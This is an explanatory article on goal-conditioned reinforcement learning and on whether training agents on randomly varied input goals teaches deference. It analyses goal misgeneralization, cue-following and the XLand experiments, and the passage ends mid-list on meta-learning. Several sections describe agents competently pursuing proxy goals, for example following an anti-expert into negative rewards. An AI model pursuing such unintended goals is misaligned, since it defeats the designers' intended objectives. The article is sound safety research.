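# Training agents on randomly varied goals given as input, and whether it teaches deference

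## What it means to give an agent its goal as input

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a single agent learns to pursue many goals and receives a description of the current one along with its other observations. The description may be a set of coordinates, a picture, a formula or a sentence. Engineers like the method because one network that can push a box to any spot on a table is more useful than a separate network for every spot. Some people who work on AI safety are also interested in it because an agent whose goal changes from one episode to the next seems to score well only if it uses the goal it has just received. They hope that such training instils a general disposition to pursue whatever goal people supply. Whether it does depends a good deal on what other cues in the training environment the agent could have used to work out what to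 do.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it receives an observation $o$ (such as the pixels of a game or the joint angles of a robot), chooses an action $a$ and receives a numerical reward, after which the environment moves to a new state. One run from start to finish is an episode. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid o)$, gives the probability of each action for each observation. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less, and training adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the expected return. Many algorithms also learn a value function, which estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state. The agent is not told what the reward is for. The designers fix a reward function, training finds behaviour that scores well under it, and whatever goal the agent ends up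 with is implicit in its parameters.

### Goal-conditioned policies and value functions

A goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid o, g)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ based on both the observation $o$ and a goal $g$ that the agent receives as input. The reward also depends on $g$, so the same action can earn a reward in one episode and nothing in the next. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) defines a goal-conditioned problem as a set of observations, a set of actions, a transition function, a set of goals, and a reward function that takes the goal as one of its arguments. It defines a goal-conditioned agent as a function from the history so far and the current goal to a probability distribution over actions. An agent may receive goals from outside or generate its own, and deference concerns the goals that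 come from outside.

This definition also admits a policy network that takes the goal $g$ as input but produces the same action whatever $g$ is. Such a policy is goal-blind, meaning that it acts on the observation alone, as an ordinary $\pi(a \mid o)$ would. Here, an agent "reads" its goal if its actions depend on the goal in any way. Connecting the goal to the network makes this possible, but training has to produce the dependence.

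A value function can also take the goal as input. Earlier systems kept a separate value function for each goal. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced these with a single network $V(s, g; \theta)$, with parameters $\theta$, which estimates the long-term reward from state $s$ when the goal is $g$. In the paper's simplest case, every goal is a square in a small maze, and the agent earns 1 for entering that square and 0 otherwise. One version of the network turns the state and the goal into separate lists of numbers, then combines them with a simple operation such as a dot product. Sharing one network is useful because goals resemble one another, just as states do. If the network has learned to value squares on the way to one corner, it has learned most of what it needs when the goal is the square next to that corner.

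Giving an agent its goal as input can let it pursue goals it wasn't trained on, at least when they consist of familiar parts. Schaul and colleagues trained a network on a random half of the squares in a one-room maze and found that it gave useful values for the other half. In a four-room maze, they trained with goals in only three rooms, and the resulting policy could reach goals in the fourth. They thought this kind of transfer depends on the network describing goals with the same features as states and having already encountered the new region as states, even if not as goals.

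Schaul and colleagues said they would side-step "the thorny issue of where goals come from". This caused no problem in the one-room experiment, because their training data combined each state with many different goals. A network could not infer the goal from the state, so one that ignored the goal would have had large errors throughout.

### Scoring one experience under several goals

Rewards for reaching goals tend to be sparse. An agent may try for a very long time before it reaches a goal even once, and until then it has little to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains its remedy with the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm learns almost nothing from the miss, but an agent could learn from it that the same shot would have gone in if the net had been further to the right.

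Their method, hindsight relabelling, stores each episode twice. The first copy keeps the goal the agent was given. For the second, the algorithm substitutes a different goal, typically the outcome the agent actually brought about, and recomputes the reward as though this had been the goal all along. The substitution is legitimate because the goal influences the agent's actions but not the physics. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose.

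Relabelling can have a large effect. In one test, each action flipped one bit in a row of $n$ bits, and the agent received −1 at every step until the row matched a target drawn at random for that episode. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent that explores blindly will almost never receive any reward other than −1. A standard algorithm solved the task only up to 13 bits, and the same algorithm with relabelling solved it up to 50. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects. They gave the agent the object's target position as three coordinates, which they varied from episode to episode. They found that training on many goals could be easier than training on one, even if only one goal matters.

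Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, take that last observation much further. Their agent gathers experience under a single objective, but the algorithm stores the separate components of each reward (progress, posture, effort and so on). During learning, it draws a reward specification, recomputes the reward of a stored transition under it, and gives the network the specification as an input. They aim to improve performance on the original objective, and report an improvement of around 10% on a set of 23 control tasks. In a side experiment, they removed the specification from the input but kept the rewards and training data the same, and performance dropped significantly. Three different ways of supplying the specification worked about equally well. The drop is expected, because identical transitions carry different rewards under different specifications.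 Since the algorithm draws the specification independently for every transition, the rest of the input contains no information about which one applies.

The range of objectives in such work is narrow compared with what the safety proposal calls for. In the version of the method that varies a single task's reward, Nauman and colleagues multiply each coefficient by a factor between 0.25 and 4, so its sign never changes. An agent trained this way may learn to value speed more and saving effort less, but it never trains on an objective that opposes the original one.

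### The hope that random goals teach deference

The safety proposal uses the same method for a different purpose. For each episode, the designers draw a goal at random, give it to the agent and reward the agent according to that goal. An agent that has settled on fetching red objects fails whenever the goal is something else, and the same is true of any other fixed goal. Its proponents reason that the only policy that does well throughout is one that reads the supplied goal and acts on it. After enough episodes with enough different goals, the agent should therefore have learned the general rule of doing what the goal input describes.

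There is a reasonable argument that training on varied goals teaches an agent to do as it is told. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) propose as a heuristic that, other things equal, policies are more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. When the goals vary at random, doing as told is rewarded every time, while fetching red objects is rewarded only when the given goal calls for it. They add that a bias towards simplicity might help, since "follow instructions" could be easier for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English". Their example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that was trained to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. But the same heuristic also gives a reason for doubt. They write that a wider range of tasks removes many accidental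 correlations between reward and features of the environment, but that some may survive. Acquiring resources is useful for many tasks, so training could reinforce it whichever task the agent is given.

What the proposal promises is deference, in the sense of pursuing whatever objective is supplied, including unfamiliar objectives and ones that conflict with cues in the environment. A cue is a feature of the environment that predicts the goal during training. Both additions matter. Carrying out the goals of the training set in the scenes of the training set is compatible with any number of habits that merely happen to give the right answer there. (Some people want more from deference, such as accepting correction, and dispute whether following a supplied goal amounts to it at all.)

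Goal misgeneralization threatens the proposal. The agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal, an unintended goal that earned nearly the same reward as the intended one in training but does not do so elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) describe it as an agent getting low reward after a change of environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. In the best-known example, a game-playing agent with one fixed goal and no goal input ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin it was meant to collect. To distinguish goal misgeneralization from incompetence, the researchers ask whether the agent's path is more probable for something that optimizes a reward than for an unoptimized policy.

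Langosco and colleagues also name two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective during training but diverge from it later. Both conditions are easy to meet, but they don't guarantee the failure. Whether it occurs depends largely on which goal is easier for the network to learn. They expect a proxy to have an advantage when it relies on simpler features or provides more frequent reward.

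*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a wider definition that does not presuppose reinforcement learning. It also requires that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task. Otherwise, the failure counts as a lack of ability. In the paper's account, two settings of a network's parameters perform equally well on the training data but differently on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the network's built-in biases and on chance factors such as its random starting parameters.

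Two tests bear on whether an agent defers:

- In a goal-swap test, the experimenter keeps the scene fixed, changes only the supplied goal, and sees whether the behaviour changes to match.
- In a cue-conflict test, the experimenter places the agent where the cue points to one goal and the intended goal is another.

A goal-swap test changes the agent's goal input, so it cannot be used on agents with one fixed goal. This is why most of the famous demonstrations of goal misgeneralization are cue-conflict tests.

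Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a three-dimensional world that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. The order varied at random between episodes and was not given as input. The agent had to infer it from its own rewards, which it could observe, or by watching a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order. In the test, the researchers replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, skilfully avoiding obstacles while accumulating negative rewards. Although the training reward was correct and the order was random, the agent had learned to follow its partner, a proxy for the correct order, because doing so worked for every order that came up in training.

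### What reading the goal is worth

It is possible to calculate how much an agent stands to gain from reading its goal. Take a task with a single decision. Let $c$ be the cue, which here covers everything the agent observes apart from the supplied goal, and let $r(a, c, g)$ be the reward for action $a$. An agent that reads can pick the best action for each combination of cue and goal. A goal-blind agent has to pick one action per cue, and the best it can do is the action with the highest average reward over the goals that occur with that cue. The value of reading is the difference:

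$$
\Delta \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{c,g}\Big[\max_a\, r(a,c,g)\Big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\max_a\, \mathbb{E}_{g \mid c}\big[r(a,c,g)\big]\Big]
$$

This is a value of information in the decision-theoretic sense. It is never negative, because an agent that can read the goal can also ignore it. It is zero exactly when, for each cue, one action is best for every goal that occurs with that cue.

This can happen in two ways. The cue may already reveal the goal, which makes the goal input redundant. Or different goals may call for the same action. If four objects lie behind a locked door, the agent must first fetch the key whichever object the goal names, so training on that step gives it no reason to look at the goal. Ngo and colleagues' worry about resources has this structure. The formula also applies to tasks with many steps, with policies in place of actions and returns in place of rewards. However,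 over a long episode the agent may also observe its own rewards, and a goal-blind policy with memory can then discover the goal by trial and error.

For example, a room holds a red, a blue, a green and a yellow ball. In each episode the designers draw one of the four colours uniformly at random and give the agent its name as the goal. Fetching the ball of that colour earns 1, and fetching any other earns 0. A lamp shows the goal's colour with probability $\rho$ and otherwise shows one of the other three at random. An agent that reads the goal scores 1, while an agent that always chooses the same colour scores 0.25 on average. An agent that fetches the ball matching the lamp scores $\rho$ on average. When $\rho$ is at least 0.25, no policy that ignores the goal does better, so the value of reading the goal is $1 - \rho$.

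| Lamp accuracy $\rho$ | Reads the goal | Follows the lamp | Always one colour | Value of reading | Expected episodes in 10,000 that separate reader from lamp-follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 7,500 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 100 |

The goal is equally random in all three rows. Each colour comes up a quarter of the time, and sticking to one colour scores a miserable 0.25. Designers who checked only that the goals varied, and that no fixed goal paid, would find nothing wrong with the bottom row. Yet reading the goal is worth 75 times less there than in the top row. What the proposal needs is a goal that is independent of everything else the agent can see, and the lamp is independent of the goal only at $\rho = 0.25$. (Below that it becomes informative again, as a sign of what the goal is not. With a lamp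 that is always wrong, a goal-blind agent can avoid the lamp's colour and score one third.)

The order in which the agent learns things may matter as well. Starting from a fixed colour, it could gain 0.75 by learning to read. But it could plausibly discover the lamp first, since matching one patch of colour to another may well be easier than learning what four different words refer to. At $\rho = 0.99$ the lamp alone delivers 0.74 of the available 0.75, and learning to read would then add only 0.01, from the one episode in a hundred in which the lamp is wrong. When reading has positive value, the best policy reads the goal, but a particular training run may not find that policy. Theorems about rare distinguishing levels (training configurations in which following the proxy reduces reward) make this worry precise. At $\rho = 1$ more training of the same kind would not help, because an agent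 that reads the goal and one that follows the lamp take the same action in every episode.

Hindsight relabelling does not necessarily help either. Suppose an agent already follows the lamp, and the algorithm stores each episode a second time with the colour the agent fetched as the goal. The agent always fetches the lamp's colour, so goal and lamp agree in every relabelled copy, and the share of stored experience in which they disagree halves, from 10% to 5% when $\rho = 0.9$. Drawing the replacement goal independently of the lamp, following Nauman and colleagues, would break the correlation in the stored data, but the agent would still learn only that fetching red earns no reward when the goal is blue. It would have to try the other balls occasionally to learn which one does.

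### Ignoring a goal and misreading it

The lamp-follower ignores its goal. An agent can also read its goal in every episode and still pursue the wrong thing because it misinterprets the goal.

Suppose there is no lamp, and in every training room the red ball lies in the north corner, the blue ball in the east, the green in the south and the yellow in the west. The designers still draw the goal at random. An agent might learn that "red" refers to the red ball, or it might just as well learn that "red" refers to whatever lies in the north corner. Either agent scores 1 in every episode. Either also passes a goal-swap test in the training rooms, because when the goal changes from "red" to "blue", it correctly goes east instead of north. The two agents behave differently only when somebody moves the balls. If the red ball is in the west and the goal is "red", the agent that learned corners walks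 north and picks up the wrong ball.

Choosing the goal more randomly does not fix this. The value of reading the goal is already at its maximum of 0.75, and the corner-reader gets all of it. The advantage of the right meaning over the wrong one equals the share of episodes in which the two meanings pick out different balls, which is zero here. To raise that share, the designers have to vary the scene. If they shuffle the balls at random in one room out of a hundred, the corner-reader still finds the right ball by luck in a quarter of the shuffled rooms. It averages 0.9925, and the two meanings pick out different balls in only about 75 of every 10,000 episodes.

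An experiment by Langosco and colleagues comes close to this case, although their agent had one fixed goal and no goal input, so it had no word to misread. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line in mazes. The maze and the line's position varied, but the colour and shape always went together. At test, each maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where it had to pass through the red line on the way. The researchers point out that whether this is an error depends on what the designers intended, and that it counts as misgeneralization if the agent was supposed to collect lines. Varying the mazes had not settled whether the target was the colour or the shape. If "yellow line" had been one of many goals given as input, the agent would have had to read it, but it could still have taken the phrase to mean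 either one.

Ignoring the goal is also easier to detect than misreading it. An experimenter can run a goal-swap test without knowing what the agent is responding to instead. If the behaviour stays the same when the goal changes, the agent is ignoring the goal. To find a misreading, the experimenter first has to guess what it might be, for example that the agent takes each colour to mean a corner, and then move the balls to check.

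## XLand: agents that read a new goal in each game

It is easy to check whether the scene reveals the goal in a room with four balls and a lamp, but much harder in a large system. XLand, the largest early example, is a simulated playground in which a team at DeepMind trained agents that received a new goal with each game. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) aimed to train agents that could play games they had never trained on. They were not studying deference, but their set-up is close to the one in the safety proposal, because the agent receives its goal as input and the goal alone determines the reward.

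An XLand world is a walled landscape with floors at different heights and ramps between them. It contains cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs, each colored black, purple or yellow. Two or three players move through the world, see it in first person and can pick up objects. Each player carries a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or sends an object or another player back to its starting place. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes in real time. A task combines a world, a game (one goal for each player) and the policies that control the other players. Each player can see only its own goal.

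### Goals as formulas

The smallest part of a goal is a predicate, a statement about the current state of the world that is either true (1) or false (0). XLand has four relations from which to build predicates:

- *near*: two things are within a metre of each other.
- *on*: a player or object is touching a floor of a certain colour.
- *see*: something is in a player's field of view, or nothing blocks the line between two objects.
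- *hold*: a player is holding an object.

Applying these relations to the players, the floors and nine of the objects (slabs never appear in goals) gives 212 predicates. A goal consists of one or more options joined by "or", and each option consists of predicates joined by "and". A goal can also require a predicate to be false. Any Boolean formula can be written in this form.

One of the paper's examples has two options. The player must either hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it. Let $\phi_1$ stand for "I hold the purple sphere", $\phi_2$ for "I am near the yellow sphere", $\phi_3$ for "I see the opponent" and $\phi_4$ for "the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere". The goal and its reward in state $s$ are then:

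$$
g = (\phi_1 \wedge \phi_2) \vee (\phi_2 \wedge \phi_3 \wedge \phi_4)
$$

$$
r_g(s) = \max\big\{\min(\phi_1, \phi_2),\; \min(\phi_2, \phi_3, \phi_4)\big\}
$$

The minimum is 1 only if every predicate in an option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is true. Suppose the player and an opponent are both holding nothing, and the player is next to the yellow sphere and can see the opponent. The first option gives 0 and the second gives 1, so the reward is 1. If the opponent picks up the yellow sphere without moving away, $\phi_4$ becomes 0 and the reward stops. The player can restore the reward by picking up the purple sphere, which makes the first option true. The player earns a reward at every step where the formula is true, so it does best by making the formula true quickly and keeping it true.

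Stooke and colleagues calculate that about 200 predicates, arranged in three options of three predicates each, allow more than $10^{18}$ different goals and more than $10^{37}$ different two-player games. The calculation assumes that a player can bring about each predicate independently of the others. According to DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 of these games in 4,000 worlds during 200 billion steps. Training therefore leaves out almost every possible goal, and an agent can handle a new one only by combining parts it knows.

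The agent receives its goal as a table of numbers, although the announcement describes the goal as text. Each row stands for an option and each column for a predicate. An entry is 1 if the option requires the predicate to be true, −1 if it requires the predicate to be false, and 0 if the option doesn't involve the predicate. A second table identifies each predicate by its relation and by the colours and shapes of the things it relates. A reader commenting on *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, warned that it is easy to overestimate the paper's accomplishments by thinking of these goals as language. The agent doesn't have to work out the structure of a sentence, because the designers have already done so, but it still has to learn what a purple sphere looks like and how to get near one.

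### What could have given the goal away

At each step, the agent receives a small image of what is in front of it, a few readings about its own motion and any object it is holding, its last action, and its goal. Its policy never receives the reward, though a separate value estimate receives the previous step's reward during training.

An XLand agent therefore can't discover its goal by trial and error from observed rewards. It has to judge whether it has succeeded by comparing the scene with the goal, or by guessing.

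The agent probably could not have guessed much about its goal from the world it was in. DeepMind counts 3.4 million distinct tasks in 4,000 worlds, or about 850 tasks per world. These tasks included 700,000 different games, so each world must have hosted at least 175 of them on average. Checking which objects were present would not have helped either, because each world in the evaluation set contains all twelve combinations of colour and shape, and the designers generated training tasks in a similar way.

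The goal and the scene were linked in some weaker ways. Stooke and colleagues describe a procedure that alters a world so that everything a game mentions is present and exposed. If they used it in training, a visible orange floor would have been slight evidence that the goal involved an orange floor. They also rejected training tasks that a random policy could do well in, so goals that come true more or less by themselves in a particular world would rarely have been paired with it.

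The other players can also provide cues to the goal. In some games all players have the same goal, so an agent could do well by helping with whatever its partner is doing. This is how Shah and colleagues' agent learned to follow its partner into negative rewards. XLand's games range from fully cooperative to fully competitive, which gives some protection against this, because a habit of helping the other player would earn reward in cooperative games but lose it in competitive ones. The evaluation set contains equal numbers of games from each part of that range, and the designers again used a similar procedure for training. Still, nobody measured how well the scene or the other players' behaviour predicted the goal.

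### Valuing each option separately

In Stooke and colleagues' agent, a recurrent network, which has a memory, first processes the images and other sensory data without access to the goal. A classifier then uses this memory to predict whether each predicate in the goal is currently true. Finally, a goal-attention module called GOAT uses the goal as a query to extract the parts of the memory relevant to it.

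The module does this once for the whole goal and once for each option by itself, and each time it estimates how much reward the agent can expect. Its design reflects a simple fact about optimal play. If a goal $g$ has options $g_1, \dots, g_k$, and $V^*$ is the highest return that any policy could achieve with the world and the other players held constant, then

$$
V^*(g) \;\geq\; \max_i V^*(g_i).
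$$

A player that can earn reward from any of three options does at least as well as a player with only one of them, because it can ignore the other two. It may do better, for instance by switching options when an opponent gets in the way. So if the network's value estimate is higher for a single option than for the whole goal, the estimate for the whole goal must be too low. The module then gives most weight to the internal state for that option, and the agent acts much as it would if the option were its entire goal. Extra training losses pull the estimate for the whole goal towards the higher one. About 90% of the time, the trained agent's estimate for the whole goal was at least as high as its estimate for every option.

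In one recorded episode, for example, the agent had a goal with three options, including putting the black pyramid on the orange floor and putting it near the yellow sphere. At the start, the agent could see the pyramid and the floor, but the sphere was behind the agent. Its value estimate for the whole goal was close to its estimate for the floor option. About two and a half seconds in, the sphere came into view and the estimate for the sphere option rose sharply. The agent then took the pyramid to the sphere instead of the floor.

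The researchers selected this episode as an illustration, so it supports only limited conclusions. They did not replay it with the sphere option removed, so the behaviour alone doesn't rule out that the agent tends to bring pyramids to spheres anyway. The value estimates are better evidence because they all use the same memory of the same scene and differ only in which part of the goal the module is considering. If the network ignored the goal, the estimates for the different options would have stayed identical when the sphere appeared.

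The design also makes XLand weaker evidence for the claim that varied goals are enough. The classifier learns from the true values of the predicates, which the simulator supplies whether or not the agent earns a reward. Like the corner-reader in the room with four balls, an agent might take "near the purple sphere" to mean "in the north corner" without losing any reward. But a classifier with the same misreading could be wrong in any frame where only the agent or only the sphere is in the corner, and the true values would correct it. The agent was therefore trained directly on what its goals meant, whereas the safety proposal relies on reward alone to teach this.

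### Choosing the training tasks

Most randomly generated tasks are useless for training, since the agent either can't do them at all or can do them without trying. The designers therefore filtered them. For each proposed task, the agent played ten episodes and so did a control policy, which chose its actions uniformly at random. The agent trained on the task only if it met three criteria:

1. The agent did not already do well. One possible setting rejects any task in which the agent scores above 450 in even one of the ten episodes.
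2. The agent was likely to beat the control policy by some margin, such as two points in all ten episodes.
3. The control policy did badly, for example by averaging less than five points.

The thresholds changed through population-based training. The designers trained several agents in parallel, each with its own thresholds, and occasionally replaced a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one whose settings they had slightly changed. As the agents improved, the filter passed more competitive games, stronger opponents and goals with fewer options, although nobody had programmed it to select for these.

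Stooke and colleagues measured what each component contributed by removing or replacing it and comparing normalized scores at the 10th percentile of test games. Without population-based training, the best agent's score was about 20% lower. Also replacing goal attention with a simpler architecture reduced it by about another 30%. Removing the task filter caused the largest drop, about 65%. So in this set-up, choosing which goals to train on mattered more than the goal-attention architecture, though none of these experiments removed the goal itself.

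A random policy ignores everything, including the goal, so beating it shows that the agent is doing something useful but not that it is using its goal. Stooke and colleagues mention that an earlier version of the agent could serve as the control policy instead. They do not suggest a goal-blind policy, which would make the filter test whether reading the goal helps. The designers could train a second agent on the same tasks with its goal input blanked out, then keep the tasks in which the first agent does better.

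Suppose the lamp in the room shows the right colour 99% of the time, and each combination of lamp colour and goal is a task. A random policy scores 0.25 on every task, whether the lamp is right or wrong. An agent that reads its goal beats that policy on every task, so the filter accepts them all, and the lamp is still wrong in only 1% of accepted tasks. If the control policy instead follows the lamp, the agent beats it only when the lamp is wrong, so the filter accepts only those tasks. With a lamp that is always wrong, a goal-blind policy scores at most one third, so the value of reading the goal would rise from 0.01 to about 0.67.

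But an agent that has learned to follow the lamp never beats a control policy that does the same, so the filter would reject every task and training would stop. The filter can strengthen the habit of reading the goal only if the agent already does so some of the time. Selecting levels by regret, the best achievable return minus the agent's own, avoids this problem because it doesn't require the agent to succeed first.

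The second criterion also limits which goals the agent practises in XLand itself. The available formulas may be extremely varied, but if the agent cannot do better than random actions at some kind of goal, it never trains on that kind.

### Rewarding the goal, then its opposite

The reward in the first two generations of agents was unusual. Because an XLand agent cannot see its reward, it has a reason to be timid. If its formula happens to be true already, moving things around may make it false. Stooke and colleagues found that this discouraged agents from interacting with the world at all. Their solution was self reward-play, which rewards the agent first for making its goal $g$ true, then for making it false, then for making it true again, without resetting the world. They implemented this by replacing the ordinary reward $r_t$ with the size of its change:

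$$
r_t^{\text{srp}} = |r_t - r_{t-1}|
$$

The rewarded goal therefore flips in the middle of an episode, but the goal shown to the agent apparently stays the same. When Stooke and colleagues later tested agents on changing goals, they explained that an agent in training always received the same goal at every step of an episode. They don't discuss self reward-play there, but it follows that the agent still saw $g$ while being rewarded for undoing it.

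This is an odd way to teach deference. The agent still has to read its goal, because it needs to know *which* predicates to change. But it has no reason to learn which way round the goal is. The ordinary reward for "not $g$" is $1 - r_t$, and the change in this has the same size as the change in $r_t$:

$$
|(1 - r_t) - (1 - r_{t-1})| = |r_t - r_{t-1}|
$$

An agent told to be near the purple sphere and an agent told to stay away from it would earn the same rewards for the same behaviour, leaving aside how the first step of an episode counts. Both would do best by repeatedly approaching the sphere and moving away. Although the agent sees a varying goal and earns more reward by reading it, training doesn't teach it the difference between a goal and its opposite. An experimenter who changed the goal from the purple sphere to the yellow cube would see the behaviour change to match, and might conclude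 that the agent does what it is told.

From the third generation on, the designers used the ordinary reward, under which the difference matters a great deal. New agents began by imitating the best agent of the previous generation, but only at steps where they had not just received a reward. Stooke and colleagues wanted the old agent to help the new one explore without the new one becoming a replica. The restriction also kept the new agent from copying what the old one did once the goal was true, which is when self reward-play would have taught the old agent to undo the goal.

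Self reward-play worked very well as a method of exploration. Agents trained with it and the task filter earned some reward in 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps, while agents trained with neither learned nothing meaningful.

### What the scores say about reading

The main test used 1,678 combinations of a world and a game, each with seven sets of co-players. None of the worlds or games had occurred in training, even with the colours of the objects swapped. Participation is the share of tasks in which the agent earned any reward. The normalized score compares the agent's return with that of the best mixture of agents the team had trained for the same game. Scores can exceed 100% because this mixture doesn't play perfectly.

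| | Participation | Normalized score, 10th percentile | Normalized score, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| After generation 2 (self reward-play) | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| After generation 5 (ordinary reward) | 95% | 82% | 112% |

(DeepMind gives slightly lower figures for the final agents, 94% participation and a median of 110%.)

Participation is weak evidence that an agent reads its goal. Suppose the goal in every game is to hold a particular one of the nine objects. A goal-blind agent could pick up each object in turn and earn some reward in every game, which would give it full participation. But if it divided its 900 steps equally among the objects, it would hold the right one for at most 100 steps. An agent that read the goal and needed 100 steps to find the object would hold it for 800, so the goal-blind agent's normalized score would be at most 12.5%.

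The score at the 10th percentile is much harder to achieve this way. A value of 82% means that in roughly nine games out of ten, the agent obtained at least 82% of what the best available agents could. A single routine is unlikely to do this over thousands of new formulas. However, the designers reported no results for an agent trained without its goal, so it is unclear how much one would have scored. Goals with several options, or with predicates that must be false, may be true for much of an episode whatever the agent does, and the designers removed only goals that were always or never true.

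The agent earned at least some reward in about 95% of test tasks. Stooke and colleagues examined the rest and found them impossible, even for a human. Most required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one, a physics bug had placed the object out of reach.

That explanation doesn't fully account for the failure, because the agent also failed at a version of the task that was possible. In a game the researchers designed by hand, the other player followed the agent, and the goal was to get that player onto a certain floor. The agent only had to walk there and wait, but it never did. After 30 minutes of further training on the game, it led the other player there consistently. By Shah and colleagues' criterion, it was capable of the task all along. The original failure isn't necessarily goal misgeneralization, since nothing suggests that the agent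 was competently pursuing some other goal. It may never have had a chance to learn what to do with goals of this type, because the filter would normally have rejected them as hopeless.

### Changing the goal in the same scene

Stooke and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to a goal-swap test. They used 500 tasks in which the goal was a single predicate and the other players stood still. They lengthened each episode and changed the agent's goal a third of the way through, without resetting the world. The agent had never seen its goal change during an episode, but it did almost exactly as well on the second goal as an agent whose memory they had wiped at the switch.

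Equal scores with and without the agent's memory show that the old goal no longer affects it, but they don't show that it reads the new one. A goal-blind agent would also score about equally, because the change of goal would make no difference to it. A score well above that of an agent still pursuing the old goal would show that the agent reads the new one, but the researchers compared it only with random actions. The architecture also partly explains the lack of an after-effect. The recurrent network never receives the goal, so it has no direct way to remember the previous one. Stooke and colleagues suggest that this separation is arguably why the agent adapts so easily.

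Two of the hand-designed tasks form a better pair. In both, the agent starts with a view of a yellow cube on the left and a black cube on the right, then has to choose a path and loses sight of the cubes as it goes. The goal is the yellow cube in one task and the black cube in the other. The final agent earned reward in both, so it was not simply always going left or always going right. But the published result shows only whether the agent ever reached a rewarding state, and it might have done so even after going to the wrong cube first.

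The agent's behavior when it doesn't know what to do also suggests that it is sensitive to its goal. In one task it had three cubes and had to place the black and yellow ones near the purple one but not near each other. It pushed them about for most of a minute, looked at the result several times, and stopped moving them once the arrangement was right. Stopping at the right arrangement requires some sensitivity to the goal, even though an agent could shuffle cubes without reading it. The network's internal activity seems to reflect the same sensitivity. The researchers could use that activity to tell whether the agent was in a rewarding state, with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%, even though the agent never received the reward.

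These results are hard to explain unless the agents read their goals well enough to act on new combinations of familiar predicates. Training on varied goals succeeded in this respect, at least with carefully chosen tasks and a lot of help in interpreting the formulas. Deference also requires following the given goal when other cues suggest a different one. Stooke and colleagues did not run a cue-conflict test, and it would have been difficult to run one on these agents because the designers had left few strong cues that could conflict with a goal. The test would require training agents in a version of XLand where, say, the goal usually mentioned the largest object, and then giving them a goal that mentioned a small one.

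Varying the training worlds did not remove every regularity. In all 4,000 worlds, players could get back out of wherever they went, and the agents learned to rely on this. When the researchers put an object on the far side of a chasm, the agents walked into the chasm and stayed there. This is a failure of skill, but the training worlds could also have shared a regularity that linked the goal to something in the scene, and the agents could have learned to rely on that too.

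A goal can also leave the agent a choice that the goal itself doesn't settle. In one experiment, the agent could put either a purple or a yellow sphere on the orange floor, while its opponent wanted the yellow sphere on a grey floor. Both spheres were equally far away. As training went on, agents increasingly chose the sphere their opponent did not want, even though this did not necessarily increase their reward. Stooke and colleagues interpret this as a growing tendency to avoid conflict, although the goal they were given did not require this. But the sphere the opponent did not want was purple in every episode, so a growing preference for purple would have looked much the same. Stooke and colleagues could have distinguished the two explanations by swapping the colours.

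## Agents that must work out part of the task from experience

The XLand agents received their goal as a formula and never saw their reward. Designers can instead leave out the goal and show the agent its rewards, so that it has to work out what to do from them. They can also give it a list of example states and the reward each one earns.

In the room with four balls, an agent with a stated goal is given the word "red". An agent that must infer its goal gets no word, but it can fetch a ball in each of several episodes and see whether the reward is 1 or 0. An agent that works from examples gets a list of rewards before it starts, such as 1 for holding the red ball, 0 for holding the blue one and 0 for holding nothing.

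An agent has less incentive to read a stated goal if it can see its rewards over repeated attempts. Suppose the goal and the lamp stay the same for ten episodes. If the lamp is uninformative, an agent that ignores the goal can try the balls one by one, and on average it fetches 1.5 wrong balls before it finds the right one. Reading the goal is then worth 0.15 per episode, compared with 0.75 for an agent that can't learn from its rewards. If the lamp is right 99% of the time, the agent can try the lamp's colour first. It then fetches 0.02 wrong balls on average over the ten episodes, so reading the goal is worth 0.002 per episode instead of 0.01.

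### Learning without changing the weights

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent over many tasks so that it adapts to a new one from experience, without changing its weights. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, used much the same design. Their agent is a recurrent network, whose memory changes at every step. It meets each task in a block, which here means a series of episodes with the same task. In Duan and colleagues' version, training works like this:

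1. The designers draw a task at random, such as a maze with a target in it.
2. At each step, the network receives its observation, its previous action, the reward for that action and a flag that marks the end of an episode.
3. The network updates its memory and chooses the next action.
4. When an episode ends, the environment resets but the memory carries over.
5. When the block ends, the designers wipe the memory and draw another task.
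6. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over whole blocks.

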